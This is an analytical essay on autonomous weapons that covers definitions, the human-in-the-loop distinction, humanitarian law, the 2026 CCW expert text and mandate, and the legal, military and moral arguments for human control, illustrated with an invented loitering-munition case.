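# Human understanding, influence and responsibility over weapons systems

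## The claim and the background it needs

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some are decades old, such as those that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones search for targets on land, and states have argued for more than ten years over whether these need their own rules. Most of this debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Campaigners want to outlaw some autonomous weapons and armed forces in several countries are building them, but both groups say that war must remain a human endeavour.

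In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, reports that critics and militaries agree that war must stay human and that the technologies people use in it must defer to human intent and values. They also agree that humans need to understand weapons systems, be able to influence what those systems do on the battlefield, and be legally and morally responsible for deploying them. Devitt names no one as the source of these shared views.

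Understanding here means justified knowledge of what the system can do, where it will operate and what effects to expect. Influence is the power to shape, limit or stop what the system does, before or during its use. Responsibility means being answerable, morally or legally, for a decision and its foreseeable results, and it depends on both understanding and influence. On Devitt's account, a person is morally responsible only if they acted freely, had the knowledge and ability to make the decision, and could reasonably foresee what would follow. A commander who doesn't know how a weapon behaves lacks the required knowledge, so blaming that commander for the outcome is hard to justify. The same is true of someone who fully understands the weapon but can change nothing about its use.

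"Intent and values" also covers two things that can differ. At a Red Cross conference, Devitt, now publishing as Conroy, argued that people had meticulously planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current wars, and that the AI had done exactly what they asked (Conroy, 2024, *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Those systems deferred to somebody's intent, but not necessarily to human values.

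### Two readings of "human endeavour"

As a description, the phrase means that people start wars, fight them and suffer from them. Conroy was describing war in this sense when she called autonomous weapons extensions of human will. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) similarly says that the only weapons that exist today are tools wielded by operators, even if the operator's part has shrunk from pulling a trigger to switching on a device. In this sense the principle is true and would be very hard to make false. Even if a government sent only machines to fight, people would still have started the war for political ends, and people would still die in it.

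On the normative reading, the claim is that people ought to keep certain decisions for themselves. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), a news report from Geneva, humanitarian organisations insist that the decision to kill, and responsibility for it, must stay in human hands. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, published a similar argument on its law blog. Its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

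The description does not support the norm, as anti-personnel mines show. In a Romanian news report, Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, counts these mines as an old form of autonomous weapon. A soldier buries a mine, and months later someone steps on it. People take part in both events, yet nobody decided that this particular person should die. A reader can therefore accept "war is a human endeavour" as obviously true without agreeing to anything about mines.

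The norm leaves open which decisions people must keep. They might be the decision to go to war, to launch a particular weapon in a particular place, or to strike a particular vehicle. An officer and a campaigner can therefore both endorse the norm, even if the officer thinks the launch was the decision that mattered and the campaigner thinks nobody has decided anything until someone has looked at the target.

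The descriptive reading has one use, which is to rule out blaming the machine. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft negotiated by states under the CCW, says that the law of war places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and none on machines.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most familiar definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they need no further input to attack. In a working paper, the lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) notes that "operator"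 means a person. Adding a program to check the weapon's choices would therefore not make it less autonomous.

That text may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense that a rapid update might curtail the human judgement of commanders and operators. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in November, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) still quote the 2023 wording as the department's definition.

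In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) told the US Congress that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. On 4 September, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted one by consensus, but called it a "characterisation", a more cautious term. Sari discusses its wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The characterisation covers one or more weapons combined with other technology into a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal effect without its human operator taking part.

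The important word is "capable". According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the group's chair said before the adoption that his understanding was that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or its designers' purpose. The group had considered proposals based on function or purpose but had not adopted them. A weapon intended for unmanned radar stations is covered if it can equally well hit a manned one.

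This breadth has odd effects in borderline cases. Lundgren and Wood object that even a system that engages only equipment is "capable of" engaging in a way that kills, because debris from a target can fall on a town. Sari worries that a distant sensor that might feed data to an autonomous weapon may count as part of the weapon system and may need the same legal review as a weapon. He finds it unclear whether the negotiators intended that.

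The chair also said that a weapon still counts as autonomous under the characterisation if people set a category of targets and the system determines which members of that category to engage. He distinguished this from the case where the people planning the attack have picked out a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation.

Both definitions cover many older weapons. Lundgren and Wood list interceptors, landmines and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar signals) among the weapons that already meet the American definition. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and many drones fall outside both. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator of a remotely piloted drone may make every choice about targets and force.

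Narrower definitions tend to decide the argument in advance. Britain's defence ministry used to call a system "autonomous" only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", so the ministry could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood think some scholars have made the opposite mistake by requiring that a system be able to alter its own internal states and perhaps its own rules. No state could adequately test such a weapon, so it would be unlawful by definition. The broad definitions are a better starting point for a claim about what humans must understand and influence, because they leave both questions open.

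Devitt observes that an autonomous weapon, by definition, acts without human intervention for some time. So the three demands cannot require a person to steer the weapon at every moment, unless they are meant to rule out such weapons entirely.

### In, on and out of the loop

People in this field often sort weapons by the human's role in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person acts. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can run the cycle by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon runs the cycle by itself once activated, and no one needs to watch.

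*Warfare* treats the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. The entry places the gun out of the loop because it selects and engages targets alone, although its commander can switch it off, which resembles supervision.

Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided gun for close-in air defence, has the same problem. It detects an incoming missile, assesses its track and opens fire. Crews have used ship defences of this type for decades, and Gisel describes their role as supervising the process without approving each interception. That sounds like a human on the loop, but *Warfare* classes both Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react is so much poorer than the machine's. As a rough illustration, if a missile flies at 300 metres a second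 and the radar detects it six kilometres away, the crew has 20 seconds to notice an error, understand it and intervene.

This dispute doesn't change how the American directive classifies supervised weapons, since one that needs no further input is autonomous either way. But the vocabulary does cause confusion. *Warfare* calls on-the-loop systems "semi-autonomous", and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous".

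The loop also leaves out much of what makes Phalanx acceptable to people who worry about other autonomous weapons. Gisel points to the limited risk for civilians at sea. Conroy cites close-in weapons as proof that such systems can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. The same gun would be more dangerous beside a busy airport, but its place in the loop would be the same.

### The law that already applies

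International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs autonomous weapons as it governs any other. Three of its rules apply to every attack.

*Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. It also protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

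A *weapons review* comes earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Not every state has joined the protocol, and Turkey reminded the September meeting that it has not. Passing a review does not make any particular attack lawful, since a soldier can still murder someone with a rifle that passes easily.

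Autonomy makes these rules harder to apply mainly because of the delay between activating a weapon and its firing. The rules require judgements about a situation, but the last person to make one may have done so hours before the weapon fires. That person may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. Gisel notes that a fighter can surrender or be wounded in the meantime, and so gain the law's protection, without the machine detecting the change. His colleague Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser quoted by WGCU, doubts that current technology can read the contextual signals humans use to recognise surrender.

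### An invented case

In a made-up example with round numbers, a commander believes that enemy armour is hiding in 40 square kilometres of farmland and small towns. She launches a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until its software finds a match and then dives on it. She sets the target type (armoured vehicles), the boundary of the search area and a three-hour time limit. In that time the munition encounters 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military and the other 980 are cars, buses, lorries and tractors.

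That makes 49 civilian vehicles for every military one. On average, the munition encounters a new vehicle about every 11 seconds and a military vehicle about every nine minutes.

The munition is autonomous under the American definition because it selects and engages targets without further input. It also fits the UN characterisation, because armoured vehicles have crews and the commander named only a category of target, leaving the system to choose within it. If she had picked out one column herself, the answer might have been different under the chair's distinction. The ban that the ICRC seeks on weapons aimed at people would not obviously cover a weapon that searches for vehicles, even though a successful strike would probably kill the people inside.

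A human is in the loop if an operator must approve each match, and on the loop if the operator only watches and can abort the dive. Both roles depend on a radio link. Once the enemy jams it, the operator can no longer stop a munition that can attack without approval, even though nobody has changed the weapon or the orders.

Distinction here means telling the 20 from the 980. Proportionality is harder for the commander to judge, since a bus she has not seen may be passing the tank when the munition dives. Her main precautions are the munition's settings. The December 2025 draft lists limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements as ways to control a weapon's effects. If traffic is evenly spread, halving the search area roughly halves the number of civilian vehicles at risk. Before she launches, the commander also needs the error rates of the munition's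 classifier, the software that sorts what the sensor detects into types of object, to estimate how many of the 980 it would mistake for armour.

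## What critics and militaries agree on, and where they part

Governments have been trying since 2012 to write down the agreement that Devitt describes. Their texts are a good test of that agreement because diplomats argued over nearly every word. The wording on responsibility has hardly changed since 2019, but the wording on control has changed several times. In the last week of talks in 2026, states were still arguing about whether "human" should apply to control as well as judgement.

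### Judgement or control

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the 2023 version keeps that phrase. In April 2013 the British organisation Article 36 asked instead for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Campaigners, scholars and many governments took up the term.

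The two phrases require different things. A commander can finish exercising her judgement before launch, but control is a power over the weapon that she can lose afterwards. In the invented case, the commander who studies the farmland, checks the munition's error rates and sets a three-hour limit has used her judgement over the use of force, even if the enemy then jams the radio link. It is less clear whether she has meaningful control over an individual attack. That depends partly on whether "the attack" is the launch or each separate dive.

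"Appropriate" and "meaningful" both leave open how much human involvement is required. American delegations see this as a merit of their term, "appropriate". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from West Point's centre for the law of war, explains that in the American view the right amount of human judgement varies with the system, the mission and even between functions of a single weapon. A defence against incoming drones, for example, may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city.

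The article also lists three arguments that recur in American statements: that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters most, that fixed standards would put armed forces at a disadvantage against enemies who accept none, and that people remain accountable in any case.

The first of these is not by itself an argument against a new standard, since writing down what the law already requires should add no burden. The United States replies that the proposed wording would go beyond existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from disarmament campaigners who follow the talks, records a 2025 exchange about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which was then under discussion. The US delegation called it a new term that the law of war does not require. It also said that states interpreted such terms differently, and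 that combining judgement and control in one package left more room for this, as the last session of the talks showed.

American policy allows the United States to develop and use lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects a number of news reports that said otherwise.

### Responsibility, which everyone signed

In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons systems, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The United States helped draft the principles and, according to the Lieber Institute article, has cited them since.

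A state can sign this principle without changing anything about its weapons, because the principle establishes who is responsible for an attack but not what that person must know or be able to do. *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots delivered to the experts in March, argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. On that view, every state that signed the 2019 principle has already accepted a demand for control. The United States accepts the principle but rejects the claim that it implies such a demand.

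States have made similar promises about military AI in general. The United States launched a Political Declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in February 2023. Under the declaration, armed forces would use AI within a responsible human chain of command. More than fifty states have endorsed it. A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that calls for appropriate human involvement. Neither document is binding, and China did not endorse the blueprint.

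"Involvement" is the weakest of the three words. A person who presses the launch button is involved in the attack, even if she knew nothing beforehand and can change nothing afterwards. In September 2026, Bangladesh and Nigeria worried that a loosely worded rule on control would require no more than this. Nigeria's delegate warned against human involvement that was "nominal or ineffective".

The CCW experts worked from a draft known as the rolling text, which their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that the version of 8 November 2024 treated human control and judgement as essential. By the end of 2025 the phrase had become "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair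 had also moved it from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. A government that thinks existing law is enough could see the move as creating a new rule.

According to the Lieber Institute article, more than 70 states backed a binding standard of this kind at the March 2026 session. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Six months later, it joined the consensus on a text containing both "control" and "human judgement".

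### The text of September 2026

The experts' three-year mandate ended on Friday 4 September 2026. With the report still unfinished, in den Bosch suspended the meeting, asked delegates to return at 7:30 p.m. and announced that the clock would stop, a diplomatic convention that keeps a meeting formally on its last day for as long as it needs. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement before anyone had published the text.

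In den Bosch described the text's contents the following week at a meeting to prepare the treaty's Review Conference, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text first characterises lethal autonomous weapons. It then affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations. The next part requires control and human judgement and includes measures for exercising them. Another part covers ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life, which rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. The last part deals with responsibility and accountability.

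So the text covers all three demands Devitt describes. Unlike any campaigners' declaration, it also has the support of the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Turkey.

The text has little legal weight. The report recommends that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument that might follow. According to a United Nations transcript, France reminded colleagues during the last week that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. Portugal added that they were not codifying or developing international law either, and concluded that everyone could therefore be more flexible.

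Turkey did the most to limit what it was agreeing to. In a long statement before the final adoption, recorded in the United Nations transcript, it said that it understood "must" in the text to refer only to obligations a state already has, and only to the extent that it has them. In Turkey's view, the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not demand constant direct human control. Turkey also said that the text does not show what customary law is (the rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty), and that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. On that understanding, it was ready to join the consensus.

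In this setting, consensus means that no state objects. States can still want different things, and a state that stays silent may not have changed its mind. Turkey described its acceptance as willingness to join a "technical reference". The rule gives the most reluctant government a veto, so what states agree on tends to be modest.

Turkey claims that the text sets no new standard, and the ICRC, which wants a treaty, said something similar in the same week. The ICRC holds that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Users must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. Turkey and the ICRC agree that human control is not a new rule, but they disagree about how much existing law requires.

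### Why the order of the words mattered

The draft that in den Bosch circulated in July used the phrase "human judgement and control". During the last week, he proposed changing it to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate that followed, which shows how far apart the signatories were.

Israel supported the change. It had objected to the old phrase because the pairing encouraged people to read it as ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. Its delegate said that, in practice, people might exercise judgement through the system's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate the system. The United Kingdom had a related reason, which was that states control their armed forces and equipment by many means, and human mechanisms are only one of them. In its view, the part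 that must stay human is the judgement that applies the law.

Norway, Ireland and Portugal were sceptical. Norway argued that because technology lets people hand more and more tasks to machines, a text should require that people can direct and limit the weapon as well as think about it. Pakistan objected that if a text says "human judgement" but only "control", a reader may conclude that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the same week, also asked for "human" to be attached to both nouns.

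In den Bosch addressed this in his next sentence, which said that human beings exercise the control, "directly or indirectly". Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one, because that sentence made clear who exercised the control. Panama was also willing to support it. The word "indirectly" suited the other side too, since setting a time limit before launch is a form of indirect control.

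The second half of the sentence caused more trouble than the word order. It let people exercise control in either way "provided they determine", based on the anticipated effects, that the use will comply with the law. Norway read this as suggesting that a decision before activation is always enough. Sometimes it is, but the law of war also requires constant care to spare civilians, which can mean reassessing as circumstances change. Pakistan objected that a state could meet the requirement by making its prediction in good faith, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. The American term from March, "judgement and care", includes care but not capacity.

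Israel disliked the clause for the opposite reason. It could imply that a human must make a determination for each specific use, which in Israel's view the law does not require.

Suppose the commander has good reason to think that the 40 square kilometres hold few civilians, and launches the invented munition. An hour later, a convoy of buses full of refugees drives into the area. If the draft clause worked as Norway and Pakistan feared, her judgement before launch would be enough to satisfy it. Ireland proposed that people should also be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, so the commander would need some way to call the munition off or shrink its search area.

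Singapore replied that Ireland's wording seemed to demand constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy, and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the wording demanded less. If the law requires someone to make a judgement at a certain moment, that person must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. A ship's crew defending against a missile might have no such moment after switching the system on, while the commander with a three-hour search probably has several.

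I think Norway's version better explains what control is for, but Singapore identified a real drawback. A munition built to work without a radio link would often fail Norway's test.

States had a similar argument over the list of practical measures that follows, such as limits on targets, duration and area. The ICRC and Egypt said that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, even if the details vary. Israel, South Korea, the United States and Canada treated the measures as tools that a state may use when the situation calls for them. In den Bosch's draft introduced the list with wording that Norway's delegate welcomed for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan would have preferred to make them mandatory, but accepted the ambiguity because it at least did not make them optional.

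States that want different things can sign the same sentence because the drafter chooses words that leave their disagreement unsettled. Each government then records its own reading, as Turkey did. The United Kingdom openly described the careful language as a sign that the text came from a diplomatic forum and that lawyers and engineers would have to work out its principles elsewhere.

The result still makes it hard for any party to the convention to argue that these weapons can be used lawfully without any human judgement. But the word "control" does not settle whether a commander may launch a munition she cannot recall.

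### What states cut at the end

The text lost several provisions in its last two days. On the morning of Thursday 3 September, in den Bosch presented a revised draft without a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other matters. In the United Nations transcript, he explains that he removed it because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have.

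That draft still contained a passage whose terms some delegations did not accept as agreed law, and he kept it because it mattered to so many others. By Saturday morning, much more had been cut. Human Rights Watch lists the deleted references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to the design and development of weapons, and to ethical considerations. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Norway regretted the loss of a rule requiring a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews for modified weapons. The ICRC noted that the text had also lost a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which had broad support throughout the three years.

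Of the three demands, these cuts weakened understanding most, because people rely largely on predictability and explainability to know what a weapon will do. Control stayed in the text, but its meaning is disputed. Responsibility was weakened least. The cuts also removed ethical considerations, which matters for the claim that weapons must serve human "intent and values". States agreed that weapons must serve human intent within the law, but did not agree to mention any values beyond the law.

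Even which law the text covers remains open to interpretation. Human Rights Watch says the final version narrowed the text from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. In den Bosch and Brazil describe it as referring to "international law applicable in armed conflict", close to wording the United States had suggested. Norway, when it first heard the American suggestion, understood it to include human rights law wherever that applies in war. Israel was open to the same wording but wanted to exclude obligations from other branches of law.

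### Who wants binding rules

Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The ICRC's position is similar, but its second ban covers weapons with unpredictable effects, which is easier to connect to existing law. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) tied that ban to the old rule against indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

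The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives *by nature*. A tank is one, because it is military wherever it stands. A farm lorry is a military objective only while someone uses it to carry ammunition, and may be a civilian object again by the time a weapon finds it. The invented munition, which searches for armoured vehicles, would meet this restriction unless the commander added "lorries supplying the enemy" to its targets.

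Austria speaks for the governments closest to the campaigners. At the September preparatory meeting it said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and that another round of discussion would solve nothing. It regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. Brazil, Norway, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa also asked for negotiations. All five considered the text good enough to start from, though all but South Africa listed shortcomings in it.

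Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate said that human control is an important means of complying with the law, and that each state should decide on its forms and methods. Campaigners could agree with the first point, but the second greatly weakens it, because a government that chooses its own form of control will almost certainly meet its own standard. Russia also argued that these weapons can reduce the harm of war.

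China welcomed the report, supported the continuing development of rules within the convention and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. The United Kingdom also welcomed the text and wanted a new mandate to build on it, but did not ask for a treaty. The United States praised the passages on control and human judgement as a critical advance, then asked for more time on how existing law applies. India also wanted further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

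Singapore made the most careful argument for waiting. It shares the hope for binding rules, but thinks a premature treaty would not be the "gold standard" its supporters imagine, because it could hardly be effective without the states that build and use the most capable weapons. The objection has weight. After talks under the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, other governments negotiated a ban elsewhere the following year, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. But waiting also has a drawback, as Ireland and Austria both pointed out, because armed forces are adopting the weapons while the talks continue.

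### The votes and the new mandate

The number of states in favour depends a good deal on the question. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By the end of the September session, the count was 76, including 70 of the 128 parties (55%). That is a majority of the parties, but not enough under the consensus rule.

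In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons with 156 states in favour and the United States and Russia among the few against. In October 2026 the number in favour rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC describes the later resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, though General Assembly resolutions cannot oblige states to negotiate. An instrument need not be a treaty, so the figure of 163 overstates support for binding rules. A better measure is the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the Review Conference that November.

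The Review Conference met in Geneva for five days and finished early on Saturday 21 November. Most countries wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations would not accept "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference agreed on "develop". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the diluted result to opposition from big arms producers.

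The mandate gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument, and the group may recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol to the convention. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

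The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate watered down. But the mandate goes further than the one that expired in September, which required only "elements" of an instrument. Austria and its allies secured work on an actual text. Russia, the United States and Turkey can still refuse a treaty, because anything the experts produce by late 2028 will again need the consent of every party.

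## Why weapons should defer to human intent and values

States removed ethical considerations from the text they adopted in September 2026, so the text requires control and human judgement without giving a moral reason for either. People who want weapons to defer to humans usually give one of four reasons: the law of war places its duties on people, commanders need weapons that serve their purposes, killing someone without a human decision wrongs that person, or human judgement prevents harm that machines would cause. These reasons support different amounts of human involvement, and some would no longer hold if machines became better than soldiers at obeying the law.

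### The legal argument

Humanitarian law places duties on people and parties to a conflict, not on machines. Some of these duties require a judgement, for example about proportionality, so a person must make that judgement. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who goes further and says that nobody can delegate justice itself to automated processes.

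The conclusion is sound, but it does not specify when the person must judge or how much they must know about the target. In the hypothetical case, the commander makes her judgements before launch. Showing that she must also judge each vehicle before the munition dives requires the further premise that only a human considering the particular target can apply the law to it.

The legal scholar Marta Bo comes close to defending that premise. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), she argues that distinction and proportionality require contextual and evaluative judgement as well as object recognition.

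She was replying to Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller argues that distinction depends mostly on things a sensor can detect. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he privately intends, and if he wants to surrender, he gains protection only by showing it. A Red Cross commentary describes the recognised ways to do this: a soldier on land can lay down his weapon and raise his hands, an aircrew can waggle the plane's wings, and a ship can cease fire and lower its flag.

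Heller accepts that some cases need more than this. Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look real and nothing she shouts makes clear that the children are playing, Heller agrees that a human would be better able than an autonomous weapon to see that it is a game.

He concedes that machines will struggle to judge proportionality, which means estimating the military value of an attack and weighing it against harm to civilians. But he thinks humans do this badly too, especially from far away. A cruise missile can take 15 minutes to arrive, and civilians may enter the area in the meantime. This is a fair criticism of human judgement, but it doesn't show that the law would accept a machine's judgement instead.

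The legal argument can also support using autonomous weapons. Heller argues that the duty of constant care to spare civilians would require a state to send an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers if doing so would reduce civilian deaths. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions and a prominent critic of these weapons, acknowledged in 2013 that this obligation might exist.

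Shany and Shereshevsky find more support for human control in human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions about the right to life, though this statement falls well short of a ban.

### The military argument

Armed forces have a practical reason to want weapons that defer to human intent, whatever they think about ethics. Commanders use weapons to carry out their intent, which is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. A weapon that departs from that intent may waste a scarce munition, reveal a position or hit friendly troops. Conroy told the Red Cross conference that no organisation wants uncontrollable battlefield systems that it does not understand.

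Armed forces need weapons to behave as expected, which helps explain why militaries agree with campaigners at all. But predictable behavior doesn't always require supervision, so this need supports much less than campaigners want. Heller's example is the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s. Once a helicopter has launched it at a sonar contact, it pursues any submarine within range. If the crew has good reason to think that every submarine there is hostile, the torpedo does what they intend without anyone choosing a particular target.

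A weapon can also follow its settings without serving the commander's intent. Suppose the commander launched the munition to stop a counterattack, and it finds a tank carrying wounded soldiers away from the front. Heller notes in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that a tank remains a lawful target while it carries the wounded, subject to proportionality. Striking it would match the settings and might be lawful, but would do little to stop the counterattack. A human subordinate who knew the purpose might have waited for another tank. Armies use the term mission command for directing people by purpose in this way, and some frameworks extend it to machines.

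The military argument for obedient weapons does not concern values, because it applies equally to a commander who wants to terrorise a town and one who wants to defend it.

### When intent and values conflict

Conroy sorts fears about autonomous weapons into three kinds: that machines will have minds of their own, that humans will have no part in the decision, and that machines will know too little to decide well. She thinks the first fear leaves out the danger of a weapon that obeys users who intend harm. She explained some of the worst AI-enabled attacks on civilians this way.

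Conroy did not name the attacks she had in mind, so her audience could not check how often such attacks happen. But her conclusion that obedience alone is not enough holds as long as it is possible to plan an atrocity and carry it out with an obedient weapon.

She also doesn't think obeying the law is always enough, since lawful attacks can still horrify the people who live through them. She wants governments to go beyond their legal duties, for instance by giving commanders a real-time picture of the civilian surroundings. She considers this difficult and expensive, but thinks strengthening existing weapons reviews would be easy. She worries about the lack of investment and interest, because she believes the technology could protect civilians better than armed forces do now.

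Intent and values can also conflict when the subordinate has better values, or at least gentler ones. The philosopher Michael Walzer tells of British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War who saw a German enjoying the spring weather, exposed to their fire. They argued about whether to shoot him and decided to frighten him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where their trenches were. The soldiers had full control of their rifles, but they did not do what their sergeant would have wanted.

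If a weapon must serve "human values", someone has to specify whose values those are. The operator's values allow for mercy, but some operators are cruel. The state has authority over its forces and can set stricter rules than the law requires, but states also order massacres. Enemies have agreed in advance to the values in humanitarian law, but those values are only a minimum, and Heller, who relies on them heavily, accepts that this law authorises as much violence as it restrains.

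The law, state policy and an operator's own values can work together if each may only narrow what the others allow. The law sets the outer limit, the state can forbid strikes that are lawful, and an operator can decline a strike that the state permits. An operator can then spare an enemy out of mercy, but can't order a strike out of hatred if the law or the state forbids it. This doesn't resolve the objection that mercy towards one enemy can endanger other people.

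An unlawful order is the hardest case. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed storing the law's prohibitions in a weapon's long-term memory, where changing them would need special permission from two people. Heller cites this idea to argue that a weapon could refuse orders to attack anything it identifies as civilian. It would then put the law's values above its user's intent. But a government planning an atrocity could leave the prohibitions out, or find two people willing to approve their removal.

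### The moral argument

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that served a just purpose and obeyed the law. They hold that taking a life is so serious that someone must recognise the victim as a person and decide whether to kill them. A machine can do neither, so one that selects its own human targets treats people as objects and kills them without the decision they were owed. Heyns wrote that a human being "should decide afresh" each time, even if a machine would be more accurate.

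In a 2018 report that Heller quotes, the ICRC contrasted ordering a strike on a specific armoured vehicle, at a street corner, now, with activating a weapon that will strike vehicles matching a technical signature, somewhere in an area, during the next few hours. It suggested that in the second case the user does not apply their intent to each attack. The invented munition fits that case almost exactly, so the ICRC's argument, taken strictly, would make it unacceptable.

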